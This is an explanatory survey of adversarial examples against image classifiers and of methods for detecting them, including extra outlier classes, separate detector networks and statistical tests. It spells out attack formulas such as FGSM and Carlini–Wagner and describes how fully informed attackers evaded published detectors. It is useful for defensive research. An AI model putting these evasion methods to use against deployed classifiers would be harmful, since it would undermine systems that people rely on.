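# Detecting adversarial examples: extra classes, detector networks and PCA-based methods

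## What adversarial examples are and what it means to detect them

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "panda", along with a probability for every label it can give. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The changed picture usually looks the same to a person. An input that nobody has tampered with is called a clean input. Many defences try to make the classifier label adversarial examples correctly. A detector only decides whether an input is adversarial, so that the system around it can reject the input.

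The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the photograph's pixel values by an amount corresponding to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The network they tested, GoogLeNet, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the caption under the same pictures in *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology review article. Its confidence was higher for the wrong label than for the right one, so the confidence score did not reveal the error.

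Goodfellow and colleagues use arithmetic to explain how such a small change can have such a large effect. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of *n* input values, and the weights have average size *m*. An attacker who shifts every value by a small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the sum, raises it by ε × *m* × *n*. No value moves by more than ε, but the total can be large because *n* is large, for example 268,203 for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, saw this contrast on handwritten digits. Noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly labelled, while much smaller adversarial changes left none correctly labelled. There are other explanations, and Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019),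 in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, still called the cause an open question.

Adversarial examples can still fool a classifier when they are printed and viewed through a camera. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed clean and altered pictures on an office printer and pointed a phone camera at them. A phone app recognised the clean printout of a washer but mislabelled the altered ones, as a "safe" according to OpenAI's account of the demonstration.

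### Correcting and flagging

A system that corrects adversarial examples must still label the altered panda "panda", while one that flags them need not return a label. What happens to a flagged input depends on the application. The simplest response is to reject it. Another is to ask a person. For example, a bank whose software reads the amounts on cheques can pass a flagged cheque to a clerk. When a driverless car approaches a road sign, there is no time to ask a person, so a flag helps only if the car has a safe fallback, such as slowing down.

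A system that refuses to classify flagged inputs will also refuse some clean ones. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that where attacks are very rare and errors on them do little harm, any loss of accuracy on clean data may be too much. They add that some applications can reject adversarial examples but must still classify images that are merely noisy.

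Researchers turned to detecting adversarial examples in 2016 and 2017 largely because attempts to classify them correctly were working poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues added correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. This cut one network's error rate on their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes. Another method, defensive distillation, trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. It appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, until Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built stronger attacks that succeeded every time. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) wrote that no defence to date had classified adversarial examples correctly, and that this difficulty had pushed recent work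 towards detecting and rejecting them.

There was also reason to hope that detection would work. Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. If that is right, adversarial examples should differ statistically from clean images, and a detector might pick up the difference without identifying what the image shows.

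### How attackers make adversarial examples

An attacker wants to change the label while keeping the distortion, the size of the change to the input, small. There are three common ways to measure distortion. The L0 distance counts the altered pixels, the L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel. In a greyscale image of 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 on all three measures. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L0 distance of 784, an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L∞ distance of 0.1.

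Six attacks appear often in work on detectors. In their standard form, all six use the network's parameters to compute gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would change the network's output. Most also use the loss, a number that training reduces and that is high when the network's output is far from a given label.

**L-BFGS.** This is the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, who also coined the term "adversarial examples". For an image *x* and a wrong label *l* it looks for a change *r* that makes

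$$c\,\|r\| + \mathrm{loss}(x+r,\,l)$$

as small as possible while keeping every pixel within its legal range. The first term keeps the change small and the second pulls the image towards the wrong label. The attack repeats the search with different weights *c*, using a standard optimisation routine called L-BFGS. In one set of pictures Szegedy and colleagues got the network AlexNet to label every altered image "ostrich".

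**The fast gradient sign method (FGSM).** L-BFGS is slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \mathrm{loss}(x, y)\big)$$

Here *y* is the correct label. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. With ε at 0.25 on handwritten digits, one network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. FGSM is attractive because it needs only one gradient computation, though it does not search for the smallest change that works.

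The basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues applies FGSM repeatedly in small steps, clipping the image after each step so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. In their experiments, each step changed a pixel by 1 on the 0–255 scale, and they ran 20 steps for ε = 16. Because the method recomputes the gradient at every step, it can change direction where a single large step would overshoot.

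Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced the **Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA)** in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. It aims to change few pixels rather than to keep each change small. The attack scores pixels by how much changing them would raise the target label's score and lower the others, alters the best-scoring ones, and repeats until the label flips or the number of altered pixels reaches a limit. On handwritten digits, it produced the chosen wrong label 97% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the input values, or about 32 of 784 pixels.

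*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) estimates how far an image lies from the nearest point where its label changes. This distance has an exact formula when the boundaries between labels are straight. DeepFool therefore treats the boundaries around the current image as straight, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats from there until the label changes. Wiyatno and colleagues report that its changes to images are about five times smaller than those of FGSM on small images and ten times smaller on ImageNet models.

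**The Carlini–Wagner attack.** This attack returns to the slow search of L-BFGS with a better-chosen objective. In the L2 version it minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where *t* is the label the attacker wants and *Z* stands for the logits, the raw scores that the network later converts into probabilities. The second term falls as the score for *t* overtakes its closest rival, and it stops falling once the lead reaches κ. With κ at zero the attack finds images that only just cross the boundary. A larger κ produces images that the network mislabels with high confidence, at the cost of more distortion. The attack chooses *c* by binary search.

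### The datasets

MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. It is easy to classify, and an ordinary network labels over 99% of the test digits correctly. Nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank paper, which is why the digits stay legible under an attack with ε as large as 0.25. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as trucks and airplanes. It is much harder, and the best methods in 2017 reached about 95% accuracy. ImageNet contains much larger photographs, which classifiers usually sort into 1,000 classes, some as similar as two breeds of sled dog. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 take little compute, so most early work on detectors used one or both.

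### What the attacker knows

A detector's false alarms on clean inputs depend only on the detector and the clean data, but the number of adversarial examples it catches also depends on the attacker, especially on what the attacker knows. An *unaware attacker* has full access to the classifier but does not know that a detector is present. A *partly informed attacker* knows the detector's type and training procedure, but not its parameters. A *fully informed attacker* knows both the classifier and the detector, including their parameters, and can look for an input that fools both.

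The partly informed attacker relies on transferability. Szegedy and colleagues found that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, even when the two networks have different designs or learned from different data. So an attacker can train a private copy of the defence, make examples that fool the copy, and send them to the real system.

Carlini and colleagues regard success against an attacker unaware of the detector as a bare minimum that doesn't show how the detector will perform against further attacks. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the enemy knows how the system works and to keep secret only something small and easy to replace, like a key. A detector's design is hard to keep secret for long and hard to replace after it leaks.

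### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold that the operator chooses. The *true positive rate* is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

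The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a random adversarial input gets a higher score than a random clean one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%, and one that separates the two groups completely has 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, preferred the AUROC to accuracy because accuracy changes with the threshold, and the right threshold depends on how an operator weighs missed attacks against false alarms.

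A worse fault of accuracy is that a useful detector and a useless one can have the same score. Carlini and Wagner illustrated this in 2017 with a detector that is right 60% of the time. If half the test images are adversarial, the detector might flag a fifth of the adversarial images and no clean ones, which would be quite useful. Or it might flag all the adversarial images and four fifths of the clean ones, which would be useless. They recommend reporting both the true positive and false positive rates, or at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

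Test results can still make a detector look better than it would be in use, because adversarial images may be far rarer in practice than in the test set. For example, a service might receive 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial, and use a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 95 | 5 | 100 |
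| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The detector raises 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If the service sends every flagged image to a person, that person looks at about 106 images for each real attack found. The detector's accuracy is 99.0%, lower than the 99.99% it would score by never flagging anything. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

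The AUROC does not reflect how rare attacks are, because it always compares one adversarial input with one clean input. Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledge that it is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size. A detector with a high AUROC may also catch few attacks at the very low false positive rates that a busy service needs.

### The 2017 re-test

The early detectors were hard to compare because their inventors had tested them on different datasets and often only against weak attacks. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them, using one common procedure. None withstood a fully informed attacker. Three of the detectors used a neural network to separate adversarial from clean images, and three used principal component analysis, which describes data by the directions in which they vary most. Two applied other statistical tests, and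 two checked whether the classifier's answer stayed stable under randomisation or blurring. Seven of the ten had no published code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them.

Carlini and Wagner worked mainly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with classifiers that reached 99.4% and 91.5% accuracy on clean images. They used the L2 version of their own attack throughout, always targeting a particular wrong label, and left out FGSM and JSMA because they considered them too weak for the purpose.

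Carlini and Wagner first tested each detector against an attacker who did not know it was there. They made adversarial examples for the unprotected classifier and counted how many the detector caught. They regarded this as a test that any defence should pass easily.

For the fully informed attacker, they wrote a new objective for each defence and used the same search to minimise it. The objective was low only when the classifier gave the wrong label and the detector failed to flag the image. They considered this the hardest step, because the search works poorly if the objective changes too abruptly from one image to the next. They recorded the average L2 distortion as well as the success rate, since a detector that attackers can always beat may still be useful if it forces them to make changes large enough for a person to notice.

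Carlini and Wagner tested the partly informed attacker only when the unaware attacker had failed and the fully informed one had succeeded, because otherwise the outcome was already clear. To simulate this attacker against detector networks, they split the training data in half and trained the real defence on one half and the attacker's copy on the other. They then attacked the copy and counted how many of the resulting images also evaded the original.

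## Adding an extra class for adversarial inputs

A classifier for handwritten digits has ten outputs, one per digit. One way to make it flag adversarial examples is to add an eleventh output, the outlier class, and train the classifier to choose it whenever somebody has tampered with the input. The classifier then acts as its own detector. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tried this on images, malware and medical data. For a classifier with *N* ordinary classes, their procedure has four steps:

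1. Train a first model on the clean training data.
2. Attack this model, making an adversarial example from each training input.
3. Give every adversarial example the label *N*+1, whatever it shows and whichever attack produced it.
4. Train a new model on the clean and adversarial inputs together, in batches that are two thirds clean and one third adversarial.

The new model replaces the first, and the system rejects any input that the new model labels *N*+1. The procedure doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it works with any classifier that can learn one more class.

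### Why adversarial inputs might be recognisable

The outlier class can only work if adversarial examples have something in common that a classifier can learn. Grosse and colleagues give a general argument that they do. A distribution describes how likely each possible input is. For the digit 7, there is the real distribution of all the sevens people write, and an approximation that a classifier learns from a limited number of training images. An altered seven is still a seven, so it is consistent with the real distribution. But it cannot follow the learned one, because then the classifier would label it correctly. Adversarial sevens must therefore have their own distribution, and a statistical test given enough of them should detect the difference.

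This argument proves less than it seems to, because its only premise about adversarial examples is that the classifier gets them wrong. The classifier also mislabels a few clean sevens, and being misclassified doesn't give an input a recognisable feature.

The argument also puts no lower limit on the size of the difference. Grosse and colleagues accept that a test might in theory need infinitely many inputs to detect it, and they restrict their hypothesis to the attacks that existed at the time. This restriction matters because each attack produces its own distribution of altered images. A difference between FGSM images and clean ones is evidence about FGSM, and the next attack may produce images without that difference.

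### Testing a batch of inputs

To look for a difference, Grosse and colleagues used a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of inputs. Take any function *f* that assigns a number to an input, average it over each set, and subtract one average from the other. If both sets come from the same distribution, the two averages should be close whatever the function. The MMD is the largest gap that any function in a chosen family $\mathcal F$ can produce:

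$$\mathrm{MMD}(X,Y)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(y_j)\Big)$$

Nobody can try every function one by one, but for suitable families there is a shortcut. It needs only a kernel *k*, which is a score for how similar two inputs are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\big[k(x,x')+k(y,y')-2k(x,y)\big]$$

Here *x* and *x′* are random inputs from the first distribution, and *y* and *y′* are random inputs from the second. The formula adds the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. If the distributions are alike, the terms cancel. Grosse and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel, whose value is 1 for two identical images and falls towards 0 as the Euclidean distance between them grows.

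Two samples of clean images never match exactly, so the test sets a threshold by resampling. It pools the two samples, randomly draws two new sets from the pool, recomputes the MMD, and repeats this 10,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random draws have an MMD at least as large as the original, the test treats the two distributions as different. This should raise a false alarm on about 5% of clean batches, and the measured rate was close to that.

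On MNIST, the test detected FGSM in all 200 trial runs when given 50 adversarial images. JSMA changes fewer pixels, and the test needed 100 images to detect it as reliably. The only attack the test could not detect reliably, even with 500 images, was one on decision trees that changed about one pixel per digit. On the malware and medical data, 50 inputs or fewer were enough to detect every attack that Grosse and colleagues could test.

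The MMD values follow the same pattern. The MMD between clean training and test digits was 0.105. It was 0.14 for JSMA images and 0.603 for FGSM images with ε at 0.275. But mirroring the digits raised it to 0.306, slightly more than a weak FGSM attack did. A batch with a high MMD is therefore unusual, but not necessarily adversarial.

The test also cannot identify which inputs in a batch are adversarial, and it becomes weaker as an attacker mixes in more clean ones. Grosse and colleagues therefore proposed complementing it with the outlier class, to detect adversarial inputs individually.

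In 2017, Carlini and Wagner ran the same test on images from their own attack, without trying to evade it. The test found no significant difference from clean data with 100 MNIST images, or with all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. As far as this test could detect, the difference that Grosse and colleagues had measured was therefore specific to the attacks they used. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would need substantial modification before they could detect adversarial examples.

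Later work made such modifications. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the failure on CIFAR-10 with six attacks but put the blame on the way researchers had used the test. They gave three reasons:

- A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels is a poor measure of how similar two photographs are.
- Nobody had tuned the kernel's width, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
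- The resampling step assumes that the inputs are independent of one another. An attacker who makes several adversarial images from one photograph breaks this assumption, and the false alarm rate can then rise above 5%.

Gao and colleagues replaced the pixels with the values in the classifier's second-to-last layer, tuned the kernel on part of the data under test, and switched to a resampling method designed for dependent data. With sets of 500 images, this version detected the attacks that the original test had missed. It also worked when the features came from a different network than the one under attack. So the negative result of 2017 shows only that a simple comparison of pixels cannot tell adversarial images from clean ones, not that the two have the same distribution.

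Adversarial images remain difficult to detect in small batches. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (*USAD*, 2026) tested the method of Gao and colleagues on CIFAR-10 against projected gradient descent (PGD), the basic iterative method started from a random point near the image. No pixel changed by more than 4 on the 0–255 scale. The test flagged 83% of adversarial batches of 50 images but 29% of batches of 10. It flagged 34% of batches of 50 when 40% of the images in each batch were clean.

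Zhou and colleagues' own test compares how widely the features spread and how much they move when the tester adds random noise to the images. It flagged every batch of 10, but 82% when the attacker also tried to evade the test. It flagged 35% of batches of 50 in which four fifths of the images were clean. Zhou and colleagues add that a harmless change in the data may also trigger the test, since it only checks whether two distributions differ.

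### How well the outlier class works

To test the outlier class, Grosse and colleagues made adversarial examples against the new model from test inputs. The model may flag such an input by putting it in the outlier class. It may instead give the input the label of the clean input it came from, which Grosse and colleagues call "recovered". Or it may give a wrong ordinary label, which means the attack has succeeded. The results below are for MNIST, with models trained on the same type of attack they were tested on.

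| Attack | Flagged | Recovered | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 99.78% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 99.93% | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| FGSM, ε above 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| JSMA, up to 80 pixels | 83.76% | 0.02% | 16.22% |

Accuracy on clean digits fell moderately, from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the false positive rate was about 0.5%. At that rate, the service with a million images described earlier would still produce about 5,000 false flags. However, in the model trained on JSMA examples, many of the clean digits assigned to the outlier class were ones that the original model would have mislabelled anyway.

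The FGSM results probably overstate how well the method works. FGSM does not steer images away from the outlier class, and an altered digit classified as an outlier counts as a detection. Grosse and colleagues adjusted JSMA so that it always aimed at the most probable wrong digit and never at the outlier class. This may partly explain why JSMA succeeded more often.

Still, the method worked against a stronger attack on MNIST when it was trained on examples of that attack. Carlini and Wagner trained an outlier class on images from their own attack, then generated new adversarial digits against the unprotected classifier. The retrained model flagged 98.5% of these and correctly classified about half of the rest. It did far worse on CIFAR-10, and attacks aimed directly at the retrained model succeeded.

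Recovery is more common when the distortion is small. Grosse and colleagues also used a substitute model to make FGSM images with ε at only 0.1, then sent them to the model with the outlier class. The model flagged 56% and recovered 43%. Recovery is good for the user because the answer is right, but the attack goes unnoticed.

Some recovered inputs also come from attacks that would have failed without any defence. One example is the medical dataset, MicroRNA, which contains five measurements for each of 3,966 blood serum samples, about a third of them from breast cancer patients. Grosse and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear model, to recognise the cancer samples. Under a weak FGSM attack, the version with an outlier class flagged 16.7% of inputs and mislabelled 3.5%, so it recovered about 80%. But the version without an outlier class labelled 87.4% of such inputs correctly,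 so the recovery rate means little unless it is compared with the undefended model's accuracy.

At full strength, the same attack made the original logistic regression mislabel 95.7% of inputs. With the outlier class, it still mislabelled 87.2%. A neural network with a single hidden layer of four neurons mislabelled only 0.7%. Grosse and colleagues think logistic regression is too simple to learn where the adversarial inputs lie. The outlier class also reduced accuracy on clean samples from about 95.4% to 93.4% for both kinds of model.

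The results were weakest on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. Each app has a list of features that are either present or absent, and Grosse and colleagues kept 955 of them. FGSM fooled the network about 92% of the time both before and after they added the outlier class, although it produces fractional values that a simple check would catch. JSMA fooled the original network almost every time by changing 2.3 features on average. It still succeeded after retraining but had to change 5.8 features, which is still a small share of the 955.

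To find out why, Grosse and colleagues tried a cruder version of JSMA that changed 6.6 features on average. After training on its output, the network resisted this attack completely, even when the attack could change up to 90 features. They suggest that the outlier class works better when the adversarial examples contain larger changes, as on MNIST, where JSMA changed about 20 pixels per image. If they are right, the method is least useful when small changes are enough to fool the classifier.

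### A null class that grows with the distortion

Grosse and colleagues treat each training input as either clean or an outlier, however small the change. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) published a graded version at about the same time, in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*. They argued that clean test data also deviate a little from the training data, so a classifier that rejects every deviation would reject many clean inputs. Their classifier therefore assigns more probability to the extra class, called NULL, when more of the image has been changed. It is trained in three stages.

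First, the network trains briefly on clean images, because attacks on an untrained network would produce useless examples.

The second stage sets the NULL probabilities. An attack changes validation images one pixel at a time until the network mislabels them. The NULL probability for a given amount of change is the share of images on which the attack succeeds with less than that amount. For example, if the attack succeeds on 30% of the images by changing less than 5% of their pixels, a training image with 5% of its pixels changed gets a NULL probability of 0.3.

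In the third stage, the network trains on clean and altered images in equal proportion. Grosse and colleagues make their adversarial examples once, from the first model. Hosseini and colleagues make new ones throughout training, from the network as it currently stands, and vary the number of altered pixels at random. The altered image's target is a full set of probabilities. If *p* is its NULL probability, *K* the number of ordinary classes and *q* the probability that a clean image's target gives the correct label, then

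$$\text{NULL}: p \qquad \text{correct label}: q(1-p) \qquad \text{each other label}: \frac{(1-q)(1-p)}{K-1}$$

On MNIST, *q* is 0.9. When *p* is 0.3, the correct digit gets 0.63, NULL gets 0.3, and the other nine digits share the remaining 0.07. The network thus learns to keep the original label for a slightly altered digit and to reject a heavily altered one.

The network with the NULL class classified 99.46% of clean digits correctly, compared with 99.35% for an ordinary network of the same design. On German traffic signs, its accuracy was 97.37%, compared with 97.77% for the ordinary network. A clean image labelled NULL counts as an error, so the false positive rate was at most 0.54% on the digits and 2.63% on the signs.

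Hosseini and colleagues wanted to stop adversarial examples made on one network from fooling another, and they tested only such transferred attacks. Their attacker trained a substitute network on 100 labelled digits, or 150 traffic signs, and attacked the substitute. When the attack could change 10% of the pixels, 66% of the resulting images made an undefended digit classifier give the wrong digit the attacker had chosen, but none succeeded against the classifier with a NULL class. On traffic signs, the success rate was near zero for attacks that changed few pixels and below 10% for attacks that changed all pixels slightly. The images that fooled the network were moderately distorted, too much for it to recover the correct label but too little for it to reject them.

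These are good results against a weak attacker, who has very little data and never computes gradients on the defended network. In some of the tests, the attacker could query the defended network to improve the substitute. This helped little because the network labeled most altered images NULL, which reveals almost nothing about the boundaries between the real classes.

### Comparison with ordinary adversarial training

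Ordinary adversarial training also adds adversarial examples to the training data, but with their correct labels. It minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{loss}(x,y)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{loss}(x',y)$$

where *x′* is an adversarial version of the clean input *x*, *y* is the correct label and α sets the balance between the two. The outlier class changes only the second *y*, which becomes *N*+1.

The extra class makes the task easier in one way, because the network only has to recognise that an image has been altered, not work out what it shows. Early results on MNIST suggest that this helps. Grosse and colleagues' network mislabelled fewer than 0.1% of FGSM images, while Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network mislabelled 17.9% at a similar attack strength. However, the two networks differed, and FGSM is not designed to avoid the outlier class. Hosseini and colleagues compared the two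 methods on networks of the same design. Their NULL class gave slightly higher accuracy on clean images than adversarial training and let fewer transferred attacks through.

In another way, training with an outlier class is harder than ordinary adversarial training, which teaches the network to give the same answer everywhere near a training image. The network must instead give different labels to images that look identical to a person, so it has to learn a new boundary very close to each clean image. The easiest boundary to learn may depend on quirks of the attack used in training.

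In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes its own extra class, so that an altered truck would go to "altered truck". When they strictly separated clean and altered images, the network did very well on clean images and against the PGD attack it had trained on, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks. They concluded that the network had memorised the training attack.

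To fix this, they softened the labels, giving each training image a main class and its twin as second choice. When the network predicts "altered truck", the system reports "truck", so the extra classes help correct adversarial examples as well as flag them. In their tests, accuracy on clean images rose from 82.9% with ordinary adversarial training to 88.8%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.7% to 58.6%.

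The second gain did not hold up against a later attack. AutoAttack tries only to move an image out of its correct class, and the easiest way to do that here is to move it into the twin class, which the system converts back to the right answer. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack that steers images away from both classes. It reduced accuracy to 29.5%, well below the 46.7% that ordinary adversarial training achieved under AutoAttack.

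## Training a separate network as the detector

Adding an outlier class means retraining the classifier, which usually slightly reduces its accuracy on clean inputs. Two groups instead left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network to decide whether an input is adversarial. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, fed this network the image itself, while Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, fed it values from inside the classifier. Both detectors are supervised, in the terminology of *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021). They learn from adversarial examples, so the defender has to attack the classifier before training the detector.

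### A second network that looks at the image

Gong and colleagues train a classifier and make an adversarial version of every training and test image. They then label the clean training images 0 and the adversarial ones 1, shuffle them together, and train a new network to tell the two groups apart. This network is not given the original class labels.

They tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They attacked the images with FGSM and a targeted variant, which steps towards a chosen wrong label instead of away from the correct one.

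| Dataset | Classifier accuracy, clean images | Classifier accuracy, adversarial images | Detector accuracy, clean images | Detector accuracy, adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.14% | 2.13% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.79% | 15.00% | 99% | 100% |
| SVHN | 93.78% | 24.53% | 100% | 100% |

The detector made almost no mistakes, even on photographs. Gong and colleagues also noticed that its accuracy on a set of adversarial images was always close to either 100% or 0%. They suggest that clean and adversarial images are in effect two completely different datasets, although they look alike to a person.

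A simpler explanation is that FGSM leaves an obvious mark. It moves nearly every colour value up or down by exactly ε, and clean photographs are unlikely to contain such a pattern. The change was also fairly large. In their comparison of attack strengths on CIFAR-10, Gong and colleagues trained the detector with ε at 0.03, about 8 on the 0–255 scale. A network could learn to recognise this pattern without learning anything about adversarial examples in general. That would fit Gong and colleagues' own report that the detector can miss other attacks and much smaller changes.

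They also used FGSM to alter adversarial images a second time so that the detector would classify them as clean, but it still flagged all of them. A single FGSM step is a weak test, however, and Carlini and Wagner later evaded the same design with a stronger attack.

### A small network attached to the classifier

A neural network processes an image in layers. In a convolutional network, most layers output a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the image. Metzen and colleagues attach their detector to one of these layers, so it reads the feature maps instead of the pixels. They build it in four steps:

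1. Train the classifier on clean images as usual.
2. Choose an attack and make one adversarial example from each training image. Together with the originals, this gives a set twice the original size that is half clean and half adversarial.
3. Freeze the classifier, so that its weights no longer change.
4. Train the detector to output a number *p* between 0 and 1, the probability that the input is adversarial.

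The detector learns by minimising the cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no questions:

$$-\big[\,t\log p+(1-t)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

The label *t* is 1 for an adversarial image and 0 for a clean one. For an adversarial image, the loss is 0.11 if the detector outputs 0.9 and 2.30 if it outputs 0.1, so a confident mistake raises the loss far more than a confident correct answer lowers it.

Freezing the classifier keeps its predicted labels the same, so its accuracy cannot fall. It also keeps the adversarial examples valid, because the defender made them to fool these particular weights.

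Metzen and colleagues had semi-autonomous systems in mind. When the detector flags an input, such a system could switch off automatic mode, ask a person to take over, and warn that somebody may be tampering with its inputs.

### Results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, the classifier was a 32-layer residual network (ResNet), a design in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. The classifier labelled 91.3% of clean test images correctly. The detector was a small convolutional network trained for 20 passes over 45,000 clean images and their adversarial versions.

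Metzen and colleagues used FGSM, the basic iterative method with ten steps, and DeepFool as attacks, with both L∞ and L2 versions of the last two. Their L2 version of the iterative method steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign, and pulls the image back whenever its Euclidean distance from the original exceeds the limit.

According to Metzen and colleagues, the distortions were too small for a person to see at any of the settings they used. For FGSM and the L∞ iterative attack, the limit on the change to each colour value was between 1 and 4 on the 0–255 scale. For the L2 iterative attack, the limit on the L2 distance from the original image was between 20 and 80 on the same scale. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each of them by 1 gives an L2 distance of about 55.

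Detectability here means the detector's accuracy on a test set that contains every image twice, once clean and once altered, so guessing gives 50%. Detectability was above 80% for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 30%, and above 90% for those that reduced it to below 10%.

The most damaging attacks were the easiest to detect because raising ε generally does more damage but also leaves more for the detector to find. An attacker who wants to avoid detection therefore has to accept that fewer of the altered images will fool the classifier.

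FGSM was the easiest attack to detect and DeepFool was among the hardest, with the iterative method in between. *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (2021) lists the best detection accuracy for each attack as 97% for FGSM, 80% to 82% for the iterative method and 72% to 75% for DeepFool. This order matches what Metzen and colleagues reported, but the DeepFool figures are lower than their description suggests. The same comparison lists 82.79% and 93.78% as results for Gong and colleagues' detector, but these are their classifier's accuracies on clean images, so the comparison's exact numbers are best treated with caution.

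Like any accuracy score, detectability does not show the false positive rate. A detector with 90% detectability that errs equally often on clean and adversarial images has a false positive rate of 10%. If a service used it to screen a million images, 100 of them adversarial, it would falsely flag about 100,000 clean images. The test set also includes altered images that the classifier still labelled correctly, so detectability does not exactly measure the share of successful attacks that the detector stops.

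### Where to attach the detector

Metzen and colleagues tried attaching the detector at several points in the network. For FGSM and the iterative method, it worked best in the middle, after the first group of residual blocks. They explain this as a compromise, because by that point the network has already extracted fairly abstract features but its feature maps still have the full resolution of the image. Later maps are smaller and have lost some of the fine detail that might reveal an attack.

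For DeepFool, however, the detector worked best at the last attachment point, where the maps are smallest. Metzen and colleagues do not say why. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image just across the boundary between two labels. Layers close to the final decision may show this more clearly than earlier ones, which could explain the result.

The results above use the middle attachment point for most attacks and the last one for DeepFool. A defender who had to pick a single point before knowing the attack would probably do somewhat worse.

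### Results on ImageNet

Metzen and colleagues then used larger photographs from ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, including palace, joystick, dugong and Persian cat. Using only ten classes saved computation and avoided classes that closely resemble each other, which would have made the attacker's task too easy. The classifier was VGG16, a network that others had already trained on ImageNet, with an added layer that kept only the scores for these ten classes. They had 10,000 training images but only 500 test images.

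Detectability was at least 85% for every attack setting except the L2 iterative attack with the smallest limit, 400 on the 0–255 scale, where the detector did no better than chance. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the usual input size for VGG16, a limit of 400 is about the same as changing every colour value by 1.

A detector trained on the same attack with a limit of 1,200 did recognise these images, with 78% accuracy. The images therefore contained a detectable signal, which the first detector missed because its training got stuck. Metzen and colleagues say that a different attachment point or different training settings might have helped.

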